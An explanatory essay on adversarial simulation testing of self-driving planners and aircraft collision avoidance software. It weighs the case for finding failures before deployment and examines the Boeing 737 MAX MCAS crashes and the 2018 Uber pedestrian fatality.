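# Finding the failures of driving and flight algorithms before deployment: the argument and the use of adversarial testing

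## The systems, their failures and the ways of testing them

Software now makes decisions in cars and aircraft that drivers and pilots once made alone, such as which path a car should take through traffic and when a flight crew should climb to avoid another aircraft. This software is part of a safety-critical system, one whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage, so its developers have to test it before the public depends on it. Its dangerous mistakes are rare, and ordinary tests can run for a very long time without finding one. In adversarial testing, a search algorithm is used to control the software's surroundings, usually in a simulator, and find conditions that make the software fail.

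### A planner and a collision avoidance system

Two systems serve as examples throughout, one from the road and one from the air.

A driverless car runs its software in stages. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a perception stage that works out what is around the car from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging), a prediction stage that estimates where each road user may go, and a planner that sets the trajectory, speed, lane and steering. The planner produces a plan for the next few seconds of motion, the car starts to follow it, and a fraction of a second later the planner produces a new plan. The driving model that the chip maker NVIDIA presents in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes 99 milliseconds to output 64 waypoints a tenth of a second apart, which cover a little over six seconds of driving. On the research vehicle in *ZeloS* (2025), a planning cycle took about 38 milliseconds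 on average. Designs differ in how much of the choice a neural network makes. The planner in *DriveAnchor* (2026), which runs on thousands of vehicles in dozens of cities, uses a learned model to generate six candidate trajectories and a rule-based selector to choose one.

An airborne collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection between two aircraft, after airspace design and air traffic control, and it acts mainly in the final minute before a possible collision. Large airliners have carried TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) since the 1990s. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains, the software projects the paths of both aircraft, assuming constant velocity. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds, it alerts the crew. If the danger is serious enough, it also issues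 a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to fly a particular vertical manoeuvre.

To pick the advisory, TCAS computes what would happen if the pilot climbed and if the pilot descended, each time after a five-second reaction delay, and normally chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then looks for the mildest instruction in that direction that leaves enough distance. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required distance is 400 feet. Limiting or stopping the climb would not achieve it, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS does not instruct the pilot to descend at 2,500. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, TCAS then re-evaluates the encounter every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advice. In simulation studies cited by Katz and colleagues,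 TCAS reduced collision risk about eightfold when one aircraft carried it, and about 62-fold when both carried it and both crews responded.

The successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), replaces the rules with a large table. For each combination of relative altitude, the two vertical rates, the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the table lists a penalty for every available advisory, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest penalty. Its designers computed the table in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, assigning a large penalty to a collision and small ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Both TCAS and ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same advice, so if two encounters end differently,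 something outside the decision logic must have differed.

### The vocabulary, on one crosswalk

A car approaches a crosswalk at 40 kilometres an hour while a pedestrian waits at the kerb. The car's planner, the decision-making software that the tester wants to examine, is the *system under test*. The *environment* is everything the planner reacts to, including the pedestrian, the other vehicles, the rain and the car's own sensor readings. The sensors count as part of the environment even though they are on the car, because the planner gets the pedestrian's position only through them, and a wrong reading affects its decision just as a pedestrian standing somewhere else would.

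A *disturbance* is a change in the environment that the tester can choose, such as the pedestrian stepping out or stopping, or the camera losing her for half a second. A *scenario* is a starting situation and the sequence of disturbances that follows. The *safety property* is a precise statement of what must never happen during a run, in this case the car touching the pedestrian. A *failure* is a run in which that happens.

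*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) states the problem formally. A sequence of disturbances *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is fed into a simulator *f*, which contains both the system and the environment, and produces a sequence of states *s* = *f*(*x*). The disturbances cause a failure when *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ, that is, when those states do not satisfy the safety property ψ. Each sequence of disturbances also has a probability *p*(*x*), taken from data or expert judgement. For example, a pedestrian is far more likely to walk straight across than to turn back halfway. A tester can look for any failure, or use *p* to look for the most likely failure or estimate the overall probability of failure.

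For aircraft, the forbidden event is usually a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time, the property is written □¬(*d*ₕ < 500 ∧ *d*ᵥ < 100), meaning that the two distances are never both below their limits. A computer can check a run against this formula and calculate the run's robustness, which measures how far it stayed from a violation. The definition ignores the shapes of the aircraft, so a simulator can treat each one as a point, but this makes the definition a proxy for a collision. The proxy is cautious, since Katz and colleagues put the probability that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision below 0.1.

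A single recorded run can refute a safety property, such as the requirement that a car never collides. It can't refute a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination, unless the requirement sets a deadline, because the car might still arrive later. But a system can satisfy a safety property without being useful. A car that never leaves its parking space, for example, satisfies a no-collision property. Evaluators of collision avoidance systems therefore count needless alerts as well as near mid-air collisions.

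### Why a failure takes two parties and some time

The property "the car must not touch the pedestrian" involves both the car's software and the pedestrian's behavior, so Corso and colleagues conclude that testers have to examine the system and its environment together. An engineer who inspects only the planner will often find no specific error. The same code stops smoothly for a pedestrian who crosses at an even pace, but might hit one who stops halfway and turns back.

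A failure therefore need not be a defect. If someone runs out from behind a van two metres ahead of the bumper, no planner can stop the car in time, but the test run still violates the property. Similarly, Katz and colleagues plot a simplified version of the ACAS X decision table, which has a region just before a collision where the best action is to give no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would help any more. Once a failure has been found, people have to judge whether it is the fault of the software, of somebody else, or of a badly chosen property.

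The decision that led to a crash may also come several seconds before the impact. Suppose the pedestrian hesitates at the kerb, and the planner treats this as yielding and maintains the car's speed. She steps out and the car brakes. Then the camera loses her for half a second, and the planner releases the brakes. Any one of these events alone would probably have ended in a safe stop, because the next planning cycle would have corrected for it. A program that labels photographs, by contrast, can fail completely on a single image. FrenetiX, a driving planner in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), computes a new trajectory at every control cycle even when the old one would still work, and each new trajectory changes what other road users face next.

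The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. If the pedestrian can slow down, keep pace or speed up ten times a second for six seconds, there are 3⁶⁰ sequences, about 4 × 10²⁸. An overview from the Stanford AI Lab describes an adaptive cruise control system whose failures involved such complicated motion by the car in front that conventional sampling would rarely have produced them.

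### Verification, validation and what the tester can see

Engineers check a finished product in two ways. According to NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation whether "the right product was done". Verification compares the product with its written requirements, while validation tests whether it does its job where people will use it.

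A product can meet its requirements and still fail to do what its users need. Suppose a planner is required to stop for any pedestrian within the crosswalk markings. It could pass every test of that requirement and still might not stop for someone crossing two metres outside the markings. TCAS is a real but milder example. Its design rests on assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that suited the 1990s, and as traffic grew it began to issue many alerts that pilots did not need, even with the software working as designed.

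With machine learning, it is unclear what verification would check. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, observe that a learned component has no written requirements. In practice the training data serve as the requirements, and it is hard to know whether they are complete. If they lack a moderately rare case, the component may behave unexpectedly when it meets one. A person's sense that two situations are "almost the same" is a poor guide to whether the software will treat them alike.

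Testing methods also differ in how much of the system the tester can see. White-box methods use knowledge of its internals, black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, and grey-box methods fall somewhere between. With access to the internals, a tester can sometimes prove that no failure exists, and researchers have done this for properties of small neural networks. According to Corso and colleagues, networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such proofs. Black-box testing works on almost any system that runs, including software whose maker will not let outsiders inspect it. A long run without failures raises confidence in the system, but it does not prove that no failure exists.

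### The means of testing

Aviation relies heavily on requirements-based tests. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers derive test cases from the requirements, run them, then check which parts of the code the tests exercised. If they find gaps, they add tests, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. This takes skilled labour, and it cannot test situations that the requirements leave out. Engineers also learn little from the coverage check when the software is a neural network or a lookup table, because nearly any input runs most of the code.

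Engineers also write scenarios by hand, such as a cyclist swerving round a parked van or an intruder aircraft suddenly levelling off. They can easily rerun a scripted scenario after every software change. For collision avoidance systems, testers vary the vertical rates, accelerations and miss distances to build worst cases. Testers can only script the scenarios they think of, and Katz and colleagues warn that listing all the challenging ones by hand may be difficult.

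Test tracks and scripted flights use the real vehicle, with real sensors and real delays, but they are expensive, and safety rules out many of the cases testers most want to see. During the development of ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. Such tests can only use geometries in which the aircraft can stay safely apart throughout, so they exclude the most dangerous encounters.

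Testing on public roads and in ordinary airspace exposes systems to situations that no one designed. A nine-month operational evaluation of ACAS Xa on flights across the United States showed that its traffic alerts and tracking of other aircraft needed changes. Waymo reports more than 200 million miles of real driving. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI calls road tests the ultimate arbiter of safety, but adds that they typically come at the very end of the design cycle and carry the same risk to life that researchers hope to avoid.

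In simulation nobody gets hurt, and a developer can run many scenarios at once. Waymo has driven over 20 billion miles in simulation, about a hundred times its real mileage. The main work is building a realistic environment. For ACAS X, researchers fitted a statistical model of aircraft encounters to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. Random testing, also called Monte Carlo testing, draws scenarios from such a model in the proportions expected in use. This is inefficient for rare events. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near mid-air collision, estimating that rate reliably takes billions of runs. Simulation also cannot reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the model.

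Formal proof covers every possible outcome under stated assumptions, which sampling cannot do. Researchers compressed the ACAS X table into a neural network, and a verification tool can check, for example, that the network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft fly level and the intruder is below. Proof requires a mathematical model of the system and scales badly with the system's size. The guarantee also holds only under the assumptions, so it does not cover a pilot who reacts more slowly than the model allows.

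Adversarial testing still uses a simulator, but an algorithm chooses the scenarios, using the results of earlier runs to pick disturbances more likely to cause a failure. Many of these algorithms use reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, the program adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to maximize its total reward. When the program is a tester, the state is the traffic situation, the actions are the disturbances, and the reward grows as the system under test comes closer to failing.

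## The argument for finding failures before deployment

Searching for rare failures takes engineers and computing time, and what they find can postpone a launch. A developer could instead release a system that has passed its ordinary tests and repair whatever goes wrong in service. The argument for searching first has four premises:

1. One failure of a safety-critical system can cost more than a long stretch of trouble-free operation gains.
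2. Every copy of the software contains the same defect, so the failure recurs until engineers repair it.
3. During development, testers can provoke a failure without a victim, and engineers can still change the design.
4. Methods exist that reach a useful share of these failures.

The conclusion is that developers should search for such failures before releasing the system. All four premises are open to dispute, and so is how much developers should have to do.

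### One accident against 100 million good miles

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, put numbers on the first premise. They imagine a company which decides that a single accident where its car is at fault outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Let *b* be the benefit of one faultless mile, *C* = 10⁸*b* the cost of an accident, and ε the probability of an at-fault accident per mile. The expected return per mile is then approximately

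*b* − ε*C* = *b*(1 − 10⁸ε),

which is negative whenever ε is above 10⁻⁸. If the car fails more than once in 100 million miles, the company should not deploy it.

If a car produces one unit of benefit per mile and each accident does 100 million units of harm, a car that fails once in 50 million miles will have two accidents on average over 100 million miles, for a net loss of 100 million units. A car that fails once in 200 million miles will have half an accident on average over the same distance, for a net gain of 50 million. The worse car could appear safe for a long time, since it has about an 82% chance of driving its first 10 million miles without an accident.

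The threshold depends entirely on the company's valuation. If the company thought an accident outweighed a billion good miles, the limit would be 10⁻⁹. The example also leaves out the possibility that somebody may drive those miles anyway. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite roughly one death per 74 million miles of driving in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. So 100 million faultless miles that replaced average American driving would avert about 1.35 deaths. If a death caused by software counts the same as a death caused by a driver, one fatal accident cannot outweigh those miles, and a car at the break-even point would save lives. In the United Kingdom the same miles would avert about half a death, so the company's valuation could be reasonable.

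The example therefore works for American roads only if an accident caused by software does more harm than a similar one caused by a person. It could do more harm by turning the public against the technology, or by being the first of many from the same defect.

### What waiting costs

If an automated car already drives more safely than people do, delaying its deployment to search for failures leaves more of the driving to people, who crash more often. In *The Enemy of Good*, published in 2017 by the American research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated the effect of such delays. They compared allowing automated cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes their main result, that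 allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions they tried and in the long term under all of them.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
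| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars become nearly perfect only five years apart, so much of the difference must come from the 20-year head start in replacing human drivers. Spread evenly over those 20 years, the 520,000 lives come to about 500 for each week of delay. On these assumptions, even a short delay of the whole technology would lead to many more deaths.

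But the assumptions matter a great deal. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, state that their model calculates the deaths that follow from whatever the user assumes, and does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, identify the most important assumption here, that everyone knows exactly how safe the car is on the day of release. In practice, a developer may believe that its car is 10% safer than a human driver when an undiscovered defect makes it 10% more dangerous. RAND concedes in its own article that there is no accepted way to tell whether a car has reached a given level of safety.

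A search for failures helps the developer learn how safe its car is, so it should not be counted only as a delay to a known benefit. The search also need not take long. Engineers can run it in simulation while they are still building the car, and Uesato and colleagues needed minutes to hours for their simulated systems. Such a search is very different from the policy in RAND's late scenario, which is to wait 20 years for nearly perfect cars.

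Later critics have disputed the benefit itself. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) points out that convenient cars will probably increase driving. If automated cars are 20% safer per mile but total driving grows by 30%, crashes rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. With that much extra driving, the cars would have to be at least 23% safer per mile to keep crashes level. Kalra and Groves included the effect on travel demand as an input to their model, so the dispute is more about what value that input should have than about a flaw in the model. Zipper also argues that speed limiters, safer street design and better public transport would prevent deaths sooner and more cheaply.

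Koopman and Widen raise a different problem with the comparison. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The driving software could then make each car more dangerous than the same car with a human driver, even though automated cars would still have fewer deaths than the average car.

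In the RAND article, Kalra suggests that the best threshold for putting the cars on sale probably lies between beating the average driver and near-perfection. A public backlash against a single crash could halt the industry, which might lead to the most deaths in the long run. The risk of a backlash is also one of the reasons the first premise needed. If a crash can delay a life-saving technology by years, the harm extends well beyond its victims, and a developer who wants early deployment has a strong reason to search for failures first.

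### Who bears the risk

Both the break-even calculation and the RAND model add up harms and benefits across everyone. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects that an average benefit does not show who bears the risk. He asks readers to imagine that automated cars replace all human drivers and annual road deaths in the United States fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but that everyone killed is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Although 30,000 fewer people would die each year, Koopman expects that almost nobody would accept this outcome.

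The example is deliberately extreme, but risk can shift in less obvious ways. A car might protect its occupants better but kill more cyclists. Koopman and Widen add that risk can shift from future road users to present ones, when people on the road today face extra danger so that developers can learn lessons that protect people later. The people put at risk have not been asked to accept it, and others receive the benefit.

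A defender of early release can answer that waiting also imposes risk on people who did not agree to it, including the pedestrians and children whom human drivers will kill next year. Koopman accepts that saving lives is good and that his approach might save "not-quite-as-many lives" at first. Part of his case is a prediction that the public will reject a technology with conspicuous victims, which surveys and experience could disprove. The claim that it is unfair to concentrate risk on one group does not depend on how the public reacts.

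The objection means that testers need more than a failure rate. A car could fail less than once every 100 million miles, yet nearly all of those failures could involve wheelchair users. The rate would not show this, but a search that finds individual failures gives the circumstances of each, including who was hurt.

### The same defect in every copy

A defect in a planner is present in every car that runs that version, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. Suppose a defect causes a crash once in 10 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would have such a crash about once every two years. A commercial fleet of 10,000 cars with the same mileage per car would have one about every week. In the air, both aircraft in an encounter may be running the same collision avoidance logic, so one defect can affect both at once.

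Copies can also fail together. Koopman and Widen mention a power cut that disables traffic signals, an overloaded mobile network and a faulty software update, any of which could affect hundreds of cars at once. Forecasts that treat crashes as independent events would not account for such failures.

However, shared software also makes repair easier. A developer can correct a planner once and send the correction to the whole fleet, whereas human drivers each have to learn from their own mistakes. Kalra and Groves's case for early release relies partly on this kind of learning. If repairs were instant and always worked, the second premise would support the argument much less.

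A defect in deployed software cannot be repaired until somebody recognises it. According to Koopman and Widen, American recalls commonly follow only after a substantial number of complaints, and sometimes after several reports of harm. The repair is also new software, which may have defects of its own. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every update potentially invalidates the experience that came before it.

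The second premise therefore holds, so developers need to search for failures before the first release and again after each significant update. Repeating the search is feasible in simulation, where the scenarios already exist. Koopman and Wagner think that collecting full-scale evidence on the road again for every update would probably be unaffordable.

### Failures that no simulator contains

In a simulator, testers can run a thousand collisions with a pedestrian, change the planner and run the same scenarios again. Before release, engineers can also move a sensor or lower the car's permitted speed without a recall. This supports the third premise, but only for failures that the simulator can represent.

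Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of yellow tape around an emergency scene. A car might classify the tape as a harmless bit of plastic and drive through it. No search algorithm can find this failure if the simulator doesn't include such tape. Such hazards may also be very numerous and each extremely rare, a pattern that safety engineers call a heavy tail.

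Koopman and Wagner illustrate the difficulty with a generous test programme of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked against 10 million miles of road testing. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of never appearing in the recorded data. If there are 1,000 kinds of event that rare, about 370 will be missing from the data, and a deployed fleet will meet one of them about every 270,000 miles. Most might be harmless, but the developer cannot tell from the data.

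In a staged release, a developer starts with a few vehicles in a limited area, monitors them closely and expands as the evidence improves. Near misses are especially useful if they are much more common than crashes, because engineers can then correct the causes before many people get hurt. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a mathematical form of this approach called *confidence bootstrapping*. The developer calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of operating without a failure over a limited future period, and ties each stage of deployment to that bound. Safe operation then raises the bound and justifies the next stage.

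Staged release is a good way to handle the heavy tail of rare failures, but it is a poor reason to skip the search before deployment. Monitoring finds a failure only when the failure or a near miss happens, usually with people nearby, so it makes sense to save it for failures that no other method can find. Koopman and Wagner, who favour releasing before the evidence is conclusive, insist that even a small pilot should start only after a decision that the car is expected to be safe enough. They also reject setting low initial standards in the belief that later updates will fix the bugs.

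### Whether road testing is already deployment

Developers usually distinguish a test, with a trained safety driver at the wheel, from deployment, when the public can use the service. The third premise applies to any failure that can hurt someone who never agreed to the risk, such as a pedestrian at a crosswalk, whether the car is a prototype or a finished product.

By that standard, testing on public roads is already a form of deployment, at least for failures that the safety driver cannot catch. Safety drivers catch many failures, but they can lose attention, and in 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Koopman and Widen argue that poor supervision, immature technology and the tendency to trust automation meant such a crash would happen eventually. They also criticise Tesla for using its customers as "beta testers", which means testing without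 a trained safety driver.

Banning road testing until the car has proved safe would not work either. Engineers need real driving to check whether their simulators are accurate. Koopman and Wagner also describe a circular problem in which only large-scale operation can remove the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty makes large-scale operation hard to justify.

Testers should search more thoroughly for failures as more people are exposed to the system. Before a car first drives on a public road, they should at least have looked for failures that develop too quickly for a safety driver to intervene. Before the safety driver leaves the car, they also need to look for the failures that the driver used to catch. The ACAS Xa team followed a similar principle when it kept the most dangerous encounters out of its scripted flights.

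### What a search cannot find or fix

Adversarial methods can find failures that random testing misses. In a driving simulator, Uesato and colleagues typically needed about 200 times fewer runs to find a failure than random testing did. It is harder to say whether such methods find a "useful share" of failures, because nobody knows how many a system has in total. The fourth premise is easier to defend if limited to the claim that a search finds some failures that would otherwise have happened in service, and does so at a lower cost.

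A developer may be unable to remove a failure even after finding it. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) describes an automated car waiting at a traffic signal, surrounded by other vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even if the car worked perfectly, it could have no room to move out of the way. More computing time would not help, and a rule requiring developers to remove every failure before deployment would keep the car off the road permanently.

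Some failures that look unavoidable are partly the result of an earlier choice. A car may be unable to stop for someone who runs out from behind a van, but its planner could have slowed it down before it reached the van. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter and makes any remaining collision much less severe. Koopman would judge a car by whether it did everything reasonable to avoid the crash, including slowing down before any particular danger was visible. Engineers can also restrict where the car operates, or in what weather. A search can therefore be worth the effort even when it finds a failure that nobody can eliminate entirely.

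### The strong conclusion and the defensible one

The four premises do not support the stronger conclusion that a system should stay out of service until it has no failures left. The fourth premise is only that some of the failures can be found, and black-box testing cannot prove that none remain. Some failures cannot be repaired, and if the car is already safer than human drivers, delaying it until it is perfect leads to more deaths.

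Safety engineers do not generally ask for perfection. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Their paper on net risk discusses a German government ethics commission that accepted technically unavoidable risks as long as automated driving does less harm overall than human driving.

The defensible conclusion is that no system should go into service until its developer has searched competently for failures and somebody has judged those that remain. RAND's researchers and their critics could both accept this. Kalra wants a threshold between slightly better than human and nearly perfect. Koopman wants cars to meet several separate requirements, such as causing no more harm than human drivers, obeying traffic rules and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. He sees no reason to hold back a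 car that meets them all. They would still disagree about a car that saves lives on average but fails one of those requirements.

The defensible conclusion may set too low a standard, because any developer can call its own search competent. Corso and colleagues say that a system is usually considered safe when testers either find no failure after adequate exploration of the possible disturbances or estimate a failure probability below an acceptable threshold. A company that wants to launch can interpret both "adequate" and "acceptable" loosely. It would help to set the safety property, the range of disturbances and the amount of searching in advance, so that nobody can stop the search when it suits them.

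Engineers also need to record how they judged the remaining failures. Automotive engineers can do this in the safety case, an existing type of document that gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. For the planner that releases the brakes when the camera loses a pedestrian, they would record how likely the failure is, who would get hurt, what they tried, and why they deployed the car anyway or held it back. An outside reviewer could then disagree with the decision on specific grounds.

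## Failures that surfaced in service

If nobody finds a failure during development, it may first appear where it can hurt people. This happened with flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, and Waymo's driverless taxis. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, has investigated all three. The public record documents well what each algorithm did and, in the first two cases, what its developer had assumed.

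With that record, one can ask whether a search could have found each failure, and which disturbance and safety property it would have needed. In hindsight, once investigators have named the cause, it is easy to design a search around it and forget the many other disturbances that looked just as plausible beforehand. The answer is more informative if the developer already had a reason to test the disturbance that caused the failure.

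### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor and mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

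According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to meet the last condition. If the pilots used their trim switches to raise the nose and the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. Repeated commands could therefore move it too far for the pilots to counter with the control column.

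In its safety assessment, Boeing considered the possibility of MCAS acting when it should not. It rated this hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the requirements for the design, procedures and training would be. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls and immediately trim away the extra force. It also assumed that they would follow the runaway stabilizer procedure if the movement continued. FAA guidance allowed all these assumptions.

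Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews of the accident flights had to deal with several alarms at once as well as the stabilizer movement, which was the only problem the simulator pilots had to diagnose.

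Boeing also had evidence that pilots could take longer to respond than it had assumed. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic". According to CBS News, the test took place in 2012 and the result appeared in six internal reports, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers. The delivered aircraft's stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and could complete the largest single command, 2.5 degrees, in ten seconds.

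Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that the limit was originally 0.6 degrees. Accounts differ on how well Boeing tested the increase to 2.5 degrees. According to the NTSB, pilots reassessed the revised function in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same. AirlineRatings reported that Indonesia's investigators concluded Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations in a simulator.

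The fault appeared in service on 28 October 2018, after a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how a third pilot, who was riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem. He told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor, and they landed safely. The captain did not record that they had used the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

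The first fix was a set of revised instructions for pilots, which the FAA ordered airlines to adopt on 7 November while work on the software continued. It chose this because it took the earlier flight as evidence that an average crew with no warning could handle the failure. This was weak evidence, because that crew had a third pilot to help. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same failure, with one sensor reading 59 degrees higher than the other. According to flight data, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The switches were apparently back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

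The second repair changed the design. MCAS now ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control to fly the aircraft. Both accident flights had sensor differences far above 5.5 degrees, so the new software should not have activated on either. The FAA also required that safety no longer depend on how fast a crew carries out an emergency procedure after a stabilizer failure. While checking that the aircraft met this requirement, Boeing and the FAA found a separate, extremely unlikely computer fault that no accident had revealed and that would have needed quick action from the pilots.

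A search before certification could almost certainly have found the MCAS failure. It would have varied the size of a constant error in one angle-of-attack sensor, with all the alarms that error sets off, and the delay in the pilots' response. It would have checked whether the stabilizer ever reached a position that the pilots could not counter with the column. Twenty error sizes combined with 20 delays make only 400 runs, so an engineer would not have needed a clever algorithm. The search would have had to vary the delay, because a simulated pilot who always reacted as Boeing assumed would probably have switched off the stabilizer motor in time, and the search would have found no failure.

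Much of this failure was foreseeable. Bird strikes and knocks on the ground can damage these sensors, and Boeing knew that its test pilot had responded slowly. In that sense, a test had already found part of the failure, but the company did not act on it.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 44 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road outside a crosswalk. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her from then on.

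| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
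| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and past positions. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. It predicted that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would probably travel along the lane. None of these predictions fitted a person walking across the road. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

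When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the car time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. After the delay, the car sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gently. It was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit and killed the woman.

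Most of the chance to avoid the crash had gone before the delay began. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 28 metres to stop, plus some distance while the braking force builds up. The test car covered its last 28 metres in roughly a second and a half. A correct prediction at any point in the first three seconds after detection would have left enough room to stop.

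Uber expected its software to make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

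Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, the company had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in which its test cars were driving themselves, and none involved a car hitting a pedestrian.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018. The revised software keeps an object's past positions when its class changes, allows for people crossing mid-block, and brakes without the one-second wait. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation with a newer version, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. This is weak evidence that the fix works, because engineers had changed the software with that crash in mind. By then, Uber's road testing was limited to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

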